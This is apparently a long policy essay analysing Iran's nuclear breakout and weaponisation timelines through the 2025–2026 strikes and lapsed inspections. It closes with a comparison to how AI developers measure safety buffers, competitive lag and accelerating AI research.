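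People also disagreed about whether six months was enough. Einhorn thought it would allow a response to an open breakout, including a military one if necessary. Some former officials thought that anything shorter would leave Washington unable to respond to a sudden expansion. On Heinonen's figures for detection and formal action, about five of the six months would remain to respond to an open breach, and about three to a well-hidden one. Either would be plenty for an air strike but too short for new sanctions to take effect, and it was doubtful that even a year was long enough for sanctions. Einhorn's position had shifted a little, since he had earlier defended a longer breakout time partly because governments need many months to exhaust the alternatives to force.

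JINSA's own standard weakens its case against restoring the deal. Misztal and Ruhe wrote that breakout times below two months could make it hard to detect a dash and respond. Their estimates for a restored deal were two or three times that long, while American officials were about to put the actual figure at as little as a week. Their argument about duration was stronger, since the six months would have begun to shrink in early 2026 and fallen to three or less by 2030. Albright and Burkhard objected that Iran could quickly reassemble whatever it dismantled, and wanted pressure as severe as that on Russia. The record since 2018 supports their point about reassembly. Whether more pressure would have worked is less clear, given how much Iran had built under existing sanctions. A temporary six months still looks better than a week, and Kahl told Congress in 2023 that a return to the deal would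 be preferable to no deal.

### No bomb

By Albright and Burkhard's definition, Iran's breakout time had been zero since mid-2022. In March 2025 the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, ODNI (2025), still judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) said that Iran "almost certainly" was not producing nuclear weapons but could probably make the material for one in under a week. Grossi later said that in June 2025 the IAEA had no information pointing to a structured programme to build a bomb.

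These judgements were less firm than they had once been. Early in 2024 the American agencies still wrote that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. The Congressional Research Service notes that this statement is missing from their later assessments that year and in 2025. Critics thought the agencies were missing the obvious. Behnam Ben Taleblu of FDD told Fox News that officials should have to explain why Iran had put so much time and money into enrichment if it was not building a weapon. That is a good question, but Iran could have had reasons for enriching uranium other than a decision to build a weapon.

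The Arms Control Association's warning against reading breakout time as a sign of intent still held when breakout time was much shorter than in 2020. Outsiders also could not rely on a breakout time of about a week to give them time to respond. Albright's group warned in 2023 that the IAEA might not detect a breakout promptly if Iran delayed an inspection. Iran had also barred several of the agency's experienced inspectors, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) described as a serious obstacle to verification. Any remaining time to respond would have to come from the work needed to build a bomb after enrichment.

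### The turn to weaponisation time

In July 2023 Blinken said that, as far as anyone could judge, Iran had not worked on an explosive device for years. He said the problem would become much more urgent if Iran restarted that work.

Inspectors reported Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but they could see very little of any work on the weapon itself. They had a partial view of work on uranium metal, because Iran would have to convert its uranium gas to metal for a bomb's core, and inspectors could visit the places equipped to do this. Iran produced a few grams of natural uranium metal in February 2021 and 200 grams enriched to 20% that summer, saying it was developing reactor fuel. In May 2025 the IAEA found the metal production equipment at Isfahan ready to operate but still unused. This was mildly reassuring, but it gave no information about work on explosives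 or detonators.

In February 2025, *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes* (Sanger and Barnes, 2025) reported U.S. intelligence that a team of Iranian scientists was exploring an older type of nuclear weapon design. The design was too large for a ballistic missile, but it might cut the time needed to build a weapon from a year or more to a few months. According to the same intelligence, Iran would have to change its policy before anyone built one.

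Estimates of the remaining time varied widely. Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an American estimate of at least three months with one of 15 days from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) cites four people familiar with an American assessment of up to three years.

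| Date | Who made the estimate | Time | What Iran would have at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | State Department official | About 1 year | A weapon, not counting enrichment |
| June 2022 | Albright and Burkhard | Within 6 months | An underground test or a crude weapon |
| June 2022 | Albright and Burkhard | 1–2 years | Warheads on missiles |
| March 2023 | General Milley | "Several months" | A weapon, not counting enrichment |
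| Before June 2025 | US agencies, cited by Reuters | 3–6 months | A bomb, counting enrichment |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence, cited by CSIS | At least 3 months | A deliverable weapon, not counting enrichment |
| Before June 2025 | Mossad, cited by CSIS | 15 days | A crude device |
| June 2025 | US intelligence, cited by Lillis and Cohen | Up to 3 years | A weapon delivered to a chosen target |

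Much of the disagreement is about the last column. A crude device that fits in a lorry or a test shaft takes much less work to build than a warhead that survives a missile flight, and CSIS attributes the gap between the American and Israeli figures to this difference. But American estimates for a weapon that Iran could deliver also differ from each other, with one at least three months and another up to three years. Reuters reported that several agencies studied the question separately and sometimes disagreed. If Mossad's 15 days include enrichment, they would leave almost no time for anything else, so Iran would need to have the other components ready. The State Department's estimate of a year was meant to include time for Iran to fill gaps in its knowledge in the fastest reasonable way.

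Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon depended mainly on secret reports about what a small group of scientists knew. This made it harder for outsiders to find and debate the assumptions behind differing estimates than it was with breakout time, so politicians could choose a number without much fear of correction. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly (CBS News). President Trump said it was weeks away. Experts consulted for a fact-check by Sherman (2025) estimated that a bomb ready to launch would take between months and two years. A gun-type bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would have been simpler. The Wisconsin Project thought that Iran could have made at least one directly from uranium enriched to 60%, without a test, though it would have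 been heavy and Iran seemed unlikely to choose it.

### Why Iran stopped where it did

Fear of attack is one explanation, and a good one, for why Iran chose not to enrich to 90%. Even with a breakout time of days, Iran would still have faced Samore's "window of vulnerability" because it would have had to build the weapon after producing the uranium. Fear of attack explains less well why Iran accumulated 400 kg of 60% uranium, which made an attack more likely without protecting the country, unless its leaders expected the stock itself to make others hesitate.

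Bargaining best explains the timing of Iran's moves. Iran made access to the camera recordings conditional on sanctions relief and removed cameras when the IAEA's board criticised it. It slowed production of 60% uranium in the same summer that it moved five American prisoners to house arrest, as part of an arrangement involving Iranian funds held abroad. American intelligence analysts, in a report described by VOA, expected Iran to answer further pressure with more centrifuges, enrichment to 90% or a threat to leave the NPT. But bargaining doesn't easily explain why Iran added a condition to a draft agreement in August 2022, if it had built up its programme to trade it away. Iran may have been holding out for better terms. If so, it was still holding out three years later, when the programme had become much harder to trade because no agreement could restore the knowledge inspectors had lost.

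Deliberate hedging explains nearly all of Iran's behavior, including its scientists' search for a shortcut. On nuclear weapons, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iran's activities "better position it to produce them, if it chooses to do so". But hedging fits the evidence partly because it predicts little. It would have fit equally well if Iran had held a stock of 50 kg or enriched uranium no further than 20%, and it doesn't explain what would have made Iran's leaders use the option to build a bomb.

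ODNI's assessment points to an argument inside the Iranian government. ODNI reported that a taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public had eroded over the previous year, emboldening those who wanted a bomb, and that pressure on Khamenei to approve one had probably grown. In that time Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and struck Iranian air defences, and Iran had lost another ally when the Assad government in Syria fell. An undecided leader might well let enrichment continue, since it keeps both choices open. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from intelligence judgements that outsiders can't check.

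Bargaining seems the strongest of these explanations up to the summer of 2022. After that, the strongest seems to be hedging, along with a growing internal argument. Fear of attack seems to have kept Iran's enrichment below 90% throughout, but that restraint depended on no attack happening. The Defense Intelligence Agency noted that from April 2025 Iranian officials were threatening to reconsider their nuclear doctrine if anyone struck their nuclear facilities.

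## War, lost inspections and an unverifiable estimate, June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and work at undeclared sites. It added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the visit never took place.

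The attacks lasted until 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Some inspectors returned later in the year. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi (2025), told its board in November that they had visited many of the facilities the attacks had missed. Iran has not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

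### Snapback in use

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. That gave the Security Council 30 days to vote to keep the old UN sanctions lifted. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, including at the bombed sites. The agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could check whether Iran was complying before the 30 days ran out. Security Council Report (2025) gives this as the likely reason the agreement did not satisfy the Europeans. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month delay. Nine members voted against it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), and the sanctions returned that weekend.

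The procedure worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not stop it, but it did much less to address the nuclear problem. The six revived resolutions order Iran to suspend enrichment, but the IAEA can't tell whether Iran has obeyed. In November the board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day in response. Ending it had limited practical effect, because Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes.

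### A second war and a missed deadline

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the country was under threat of attack. Later that month American and Iranian negotiators held two rounds of indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Two days after the second round, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran fired on Israel and on targets in the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil.

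Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June Pezeshkian and President Trump signed the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to settle the future of Iran's enriched uranium by a method to be worked out later, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. They put off the question of enrichment. Until a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme at its "current status quo".

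No outsider could say what that status quo was. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, asked whether Iran would break the memorandum if it dug out buried uranium in the name of safety or environmental protection. Washington would say yes, but the text did not make this clear. Acton compared this with two European deals with Iran, in 2003 and 2004, that collapsed because the two sides interpreted a vague phrase differently. Acton thinks the 159-page JCPOA worked because it was precise. That may overstate the value of precise drafting, which did not keep the United States in the deal, but it at least lets states tell when somebody has broken a limit.

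The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). By late July American analysts thought the strikes then under way were unlikely to soften Iran's position, and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. Ten days later Trump was saying Washington was not negotiating, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026).

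On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the formal consequence of a finding it had made nearly fifteen months earlier. The board had repeatedly put off the referral to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. Heinonen had estimated that formal action of this kind would take a week or two. The board would surely move faster if Iran were dashing for a bomb than it did on this finding, which concerned old traces of uranium, but Heinonen's estimate is still the best case. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, expected little to follow from the referral because Russia and China hold vetoes.

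By early December there were no formal talks. In the autumn US Vice President JD Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct negotiations. Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). On 5 December Araghchi said in Doha that talks could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if Washington showed it was serious. The same day an Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed and promised to break the American blockade, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

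### What the strikes did to the calculation

The strikes affected some inputs to a breakout estimate much more than others. The middle column shows the inputs just before the first attack, using the IAEA's estimates for uranium and the Wisconsin Project's for capacity.

| Input | June 2025 | What outsiders knew in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at up to 60% | 440.9 kg | The IAEA believes more than 200 kg is at one site; it has verified none since the attacks |
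| Uranium at up to 20% | 184.1 kg | Unverified |
| Uranium at up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | Unverified |
| Enrichment capacity | About 130 SWU a day | The three plants that had been operating are destroyed or badly damaged |
| Spare centrifuges | Unknown since 2021 | Still unknown, though the attacks hit known workshops |
| Set-up time | Days | Unknown, and may include digging out the uranium and building a plant |

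The figure of 440.9 kg was reliable for its date, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and the IAEA had estimated the rest from the plants' past output. By early December 2026 it was nearly eighteen months old, though the IAEA's guideline is to verify such material every month. According to the Congressional Research Service, Araghchi said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Grossi thinks the stock is still in Iran, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists three other places where some of it may be: Fordow, a tunnel site dug at Natanz in 2007, and Pickaxe Mountain, a newer complex nearby.

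The June 2025 strikes did much more damage to Iran's known centrifuges than to its uranium. They wrecked the enrichment plants and hit the workshops at Karaj and Kalaye Electric, and both American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. It is unclear how many centrifuges survived elsewhere. The next table applies the earlier formula to a secret plant with one or ten cascades of 170 IR-6s, excluding set-up time.

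| Starting uranium | One cascade | Ten cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 days | 2 days |
| 20% | 6 months | 18 days |
| 4.5% | 20 months | 2 months |
| Natural | 5 years | 6 months |

As long as Iran can reach about 50 kg of its 60% uranium, bombing nine cascades out of ten only lengthens the enrichment from two days to three weeks. Removing the 60% and 20% uranium and leaving one cascade would lengthen it to well over a year. The attacks damaged the cascades thoroughly, but nobody outside Iran has been able to measure how much of this uranium, if any, they put out of reach by burying it or rupturing its containers.

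The 2026 war, fought mostly against conventional targets, changed these inputs very little. The attackers also damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz, struck Karaj again, and hit a uranium mill and the heavy-water plant. Iran already had tonnes of enriched uranium, so it did not need more ore or heavy water for a first bomb.

Weaponisation time probably grew too. The June 2025 strikes hit conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan, where the IAEA had found equipment for making uranium metal just before the war. The institute says both campaigns also struck sites linked to weapons work, which the IAEA's reports do not cover. Outsiders could see little of that work before the strikes, so they have no baseline for measuring the damage.

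### The plant nobody has seen

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attack. Iran has supplied no design plans, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in the tunnel complex where the agency thinks much of the uranium enriched to 60% is. Iran said in February that the plant had been "subjected to" military attack, but did not say whether it had held any uranium.

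If the diplomats are right, the uranium and the enrichment plant may be under the same mountain. Iran could then move the uranium to the plant without satellites seeing it. But the plant may have been empty in June 2025. Nobody has said publicly that Iran had installed centrifuges there, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive updated assessment of Iranian nuclear sites* describes the tunnels as heavily damaged.

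The same IAEA report mentions "regular vehicular activity" at the entrance to the tunnels, and the Arms Control Association thinks the agency is worried that Iran is moving uranium towards the plant. But the November report may be describing old traffic, since the IAEA's June report used the same words for what satellite images had shown by 6 February. At least some of the vehicles may also have been there to seal the tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) identifies six dump trucks full of soil on the road to the tunnels on 29 January, when construction vehicles were burying one of the entrances. This was a month before the second war, and Iran had good reason to protect the tunnels against bombs or a raid. Burying the uranium would also slow Iran down if it wanted to use it. However, one entrance still seemed to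 be open, and images of a road can't show what is in a lorry.

Iran says it refuses inspections because Trump keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. According to the Associated Press, it also told the IAEA that it was worried about leaks, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its programme. Iran has reason to fear that a precise inventory would help an attacker choose targets. But its legal obligation to allow inspections still applies in a war, and the refusal covers the uranium that worries other governments most. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June and September 2026, but it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and has little bearing on breakout time.

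### Nine months to a year, but for what?

The best-known estimate since the June 2025 strikes comes from a Reuters report of 4 May 2026 by Slattery, Landay and Banco. Their sources said that after those strikes American agencies estimated Iran would need up to a year to build a nuclear weapon, and that they had not changed this estimate after two months of the new war. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) gives a range of about nine months to a year. Before June 2025, the same agencies had estimated three to six months.

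This timeline covers both making the material and building the bomb, though press reports often call it breakout time. The JCPOA's one-year breakout time and the "less than one week" of May 2025 cover only the material, so they aren't comparable with it. The table lists the two quantities separately.

| Period | Enough weapon-grade uranium | A complete weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Under the JCPOA | About a year | About a year, with the two kinds of work overlapping |
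| Just before June 2025 | Probably less than a week | 3–6 months |
| After June 2025 | No public US estimate | 9–12 months |
| After the spring 2026 attacks | No public US estimate | 9–12 months |

By the intelligence agencies' estimates, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need, whereas the Pentagon said in 2025 that they had set the programme back by up to two years. Middle East Eye describes the Pentagon's figure as double the agencies', but that compares the Pentagon's estimate of the delay with the agencies' estimate of the total time. Trump's claim that the attack had "obliterated" the programme is even further from the agencies' view.

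It is hard to know how far to rely on the estimate. A year could mean that Iran would need months to recover uranium and set up centrifuges, or that it could do this quickly and would spend most of the year building the weapon. These two cases would call for different responses, and the public reports don't make clear which one the analysts meant. The estimate may have stayed the same because the new attacks did little damage to the nuclear programme, which fits the choice of targets, or because the analysts had too little new information to revise it. In October, the Congressional Research Service called the current timeline for weaponisation "unclear".

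### Would zero be enough?

With the old stock unverified, the most ambitious proposal in the 2026 talks was "zero-zero", which meant no enrichment for some period and no enriched uranium left in Iran. Trump suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment, while Iran wanted a shorter one. Even zero-zero, which sounds far stricter than the JCPOA, would give a breakout time of only six or seven months, which is what *Coming Up Short* calculated for a start with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium.

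The reason is speed. That model has Iran installing six cascades of IR-6s a month. Since the number of cascades grows steadily, the total work done grows with the square of the time. If Iran installs *r* cascades a month, at 1,020 SWU a year each, then after *t* months it has done

$$S = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1020\,r}{12} \times t^2 = 42.5\,r\,t^2$$

Producing enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes 5,400 SWU, which Iran could complete in 4.6 months if it installed six cascades a month. *Coming Up Short* gives a longer time because it counts machines only from the month after Iran installs them and allows up to two months for a separate final stage. The table shows the times at slower installation rates. The third column assumes that Iran has diluted its 60% uranium to 3.67% and kept it, which the June memorandum would allow.

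| Cascades installed per month | Months from zero stock | Months with diluted uranium kept in Iran | IR-6s needed from zero stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 1,900 |
| ½ | 15.9 | 9.5 | 1,400 |

Zero-zero would meet the one-year standard only if Iran could install no more than about one cascade a month. The fastest case needs about 4,700 centrifuges in under five months, and Iran may well not have them after the attacks on its workshops. In 2025 it may have been using stockpiled centrifuges rather than making new ones, and a shortage of raw materials could slow it now. *Coming Up Short* argues that a government would need to be very sure of these numbers before basing a deal on them.

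The third column matters because Iran has refused to send the uranium abroad. Rezaei repeated in November that it would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father Ali as supreme leader during the war, reportedly thinks that exporting it would leave Iran more exposed to attack (the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). Diluting the uranium in Iran would still be much better than leaving it at 60%, but it would add roughly nine tonnes of reactor-grade uranium to the six Iran already had, which cuts the breakout time by about 40% at every rate in the table.

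"Zero stock" would also be difficult to prove. Iran would need to hold back only about 49 kg of the 440.9 kg to have enough for a bomb. If inspectors reached the tunnels and found 380 kg, they would have to decide whether the missing 61 kg had leaked from broken cylinders or was somewhere else. Iran could plausibly blame the bombing for the shortfall in either case.

If a deal already requires zero centrifuges, any further breakout time has to come from other terms. *Coming Up Short* suggests destroying stored machines and restoring inspections to verify their destruction. Limits on rotor production would also help, since holding Iran to one new cascade a month would more than double the time in the top row. *Coming Up Short* reports no sign of such terms in the leaks from the talks.

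### Did force buy more time than the deal?

In November 2026 Trump told reporters that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". There is a serious case for this view. The strikes destroyed plants that the JCPOA had left running, and there has been no public report of Iran enriching uranium since. Holding back in June 2025 would not have preserved a year's breakout time, because that had already been lost by early 2020, and the deal's cap on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026 anyway.

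The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* accepts that the attacks set the programme back but argues that they cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. The intelligence estimate supports this. After two wars, Iran was nine months to a year from a weapon, roughly where the deal had put it in 2016, on the only comparison that uses the same endpoint. All of the added time came from the first war. American analysts detected no further delay from the second, which by Iran's count cut shipping through Hormuz from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day.

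The two periods also differ in how much of the breakout time governments could use to respond. Under the JCPOA, inspectors could enter the enrichment plants every day, so most of the year would have been left for a response. In 2026 a breakout would begin at a place the IAEA can't visit, with uranium it can't count, and governments would depend on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. These can be useful. Western agencies exposed Fordow before it opened, and commercial satellite images showed the dump trucks at Isfahan. But if governments took six months to spot a new plant and agree on what it was, they would have only six months of a one-year breakout left to respond, and nobody would know when the breakout had started.

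Supporters of force could answer that Iran now knows it will be bombed if it is caught, which may deter it better than inspections would. That is possible, and Iran's government says it does not want a bomb. But Iran also faced this threat before February 2026, and the threat was its reason for keeping inspectors out.

I think the strikes gained time compared with June 2025, but no more than the deal had. They targeted the part of the programme that Iran can rebuild. Araghchi has suggested that, in the talks before the second war, Iran offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium. If the offer was real, dilution would have lengthened the enrichment time for a single hidden cascade from three weeks to more than a year and a half, which the bombing could not do.

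## Measuring how close an AI developer is to a dangerous capability, 2023–2026

An analyst estimating Iran's breakout time needs a starting stock of uranium, an enrichment rate and an agreed final amount. AI companies and researchers have measures for parts of a similar calculation, but its endpoint is a capability rather than an amount of material. They worry, for example, about an AI model that could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon, or one that could take over the research that produces better models. Nobody has combined these measures into a single figure that governments use.

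| Measure | What it counts | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Growth in training effort, or months | A model that tests as safe | A model with the dangerous capability |
| Lag | Months | The day a leading model reaches a given score | The day a follower's model reaches the same score |
| Pace of progress | Improvement per year, as a multiple of an earlier rate | A baseline period | None, because it is a speed |
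| Automation forecast | Months or years | Today | AI that could replace a company's researchers |

### Safety buffers in company policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to issue such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained and tested, so a dangerous capability can appear between two tests. Anthropic therefore set a warning threshold below the dangerous level and planned to test often enough that no model could go from below the threshold to the dangerous level between tests.

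Anthropic measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. A company that doubles its computing power and makes its training twice as efficient has quadrupled its effective compute. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. It set the warning line a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would test just under the line and not be tested again until its effective compute had quadrupled. By then it would be past the line, and Anthropic would have only a further 1.5-fold increase in which to respond before the model reached the dangerous level.

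Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, while Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to test at every sixfold increase and every three months. These intervals, like the JCPOA's one-year breakout time, look like round numbers that people chose by judgement.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both later changed their fixed testing intervals. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six. Google DeepMind dropped its intervals in February 2025, saying instead that it might test more often if progress outpaced its buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, replaces the compute interval with a calendar schedule, under which Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also has to publish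 an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. GovAI thought being honest about this was better than keeping commitments the company would not honour, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

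A risk report describes how close a developer is to a dangerous capability on a certain date, much as the IAEA's quarterly reports describe Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike a buffer, it does not guarantee a margin of safety. It is also largely the company's own account. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

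### How far behind the followers are

Anthropic has committed to delay further development if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the size of its lead limits how long the delay can last.

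Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures lag as the number of months between the date the leading model reached a certain score and the date a follower's model first matched it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, citing work by Epoch's Luke Emberson. That figure is an average since 2023, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months during that period.

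Epoch has also estimated the lag of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download. Epoch put this lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. By September 2026 the lag was roughly six to eight months, close to the figure for China because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

A seven-month lag does not mean the leader would have seven months of warning. The lag measures how long a follower took to catch up while the leader was also advancing and the follower could learn from the leader's published ideas and train on its models' answers. The follower's catch-up time could be quite different if the leader stopped. The usual comparison also covers only released models, so it will understate an American lead if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies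 do.

### Is progress speeding up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on pace. A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

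METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The result depends a good deal on the choice of models and methods. The first figure below comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and the rest come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
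|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, before adding the latest unreleased ones | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including those | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, but doesn't settle which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

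METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend over the next year. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, since publishing a method for speeding up research would shorten everyone's time to a dangerous capability. It does mean that these estimates are harder to verify than breakout estimates for Iran, which anyone could redo from the IAEA's published figures.

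Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checked the estimate by asking how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour:

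$$\text{speed-up in algorithms} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up in labour}}$$

A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms therefore needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. In July, METR (2026) had guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times faster would double overall research and development. This fits the same square-root rule if the doubling refers to research output alone, because √3.5 is about 1.9. The agreement between these figures is encouraging, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys on that point.

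Anthropic's rate may not hold for the whole industry. METR's figure for all developers is lower, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Under its policy, Anthropic counts AI research as automated if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the pace it would expect and the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

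*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows this threshold through three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

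Taking expectations into account is sensible, because a speedup in research shows up in test scores only after that research is finished. But it leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

### The same buffer buys less time

Anthropic's policy illustrates a doubling of the pace with an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold, a threefold gain from more compute multiplied by a threefold gain from better algorithms. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. The next table applies these figures, taken as yearly rates, to the buffers and lags above.

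| | 9 times a year | 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow fourfold (the 2023 test interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to grow sixfold (the 2023 buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time to grow by 1.5 (the worst-case margin) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Growth in three months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Growth in six months | 3 times | 9 times |
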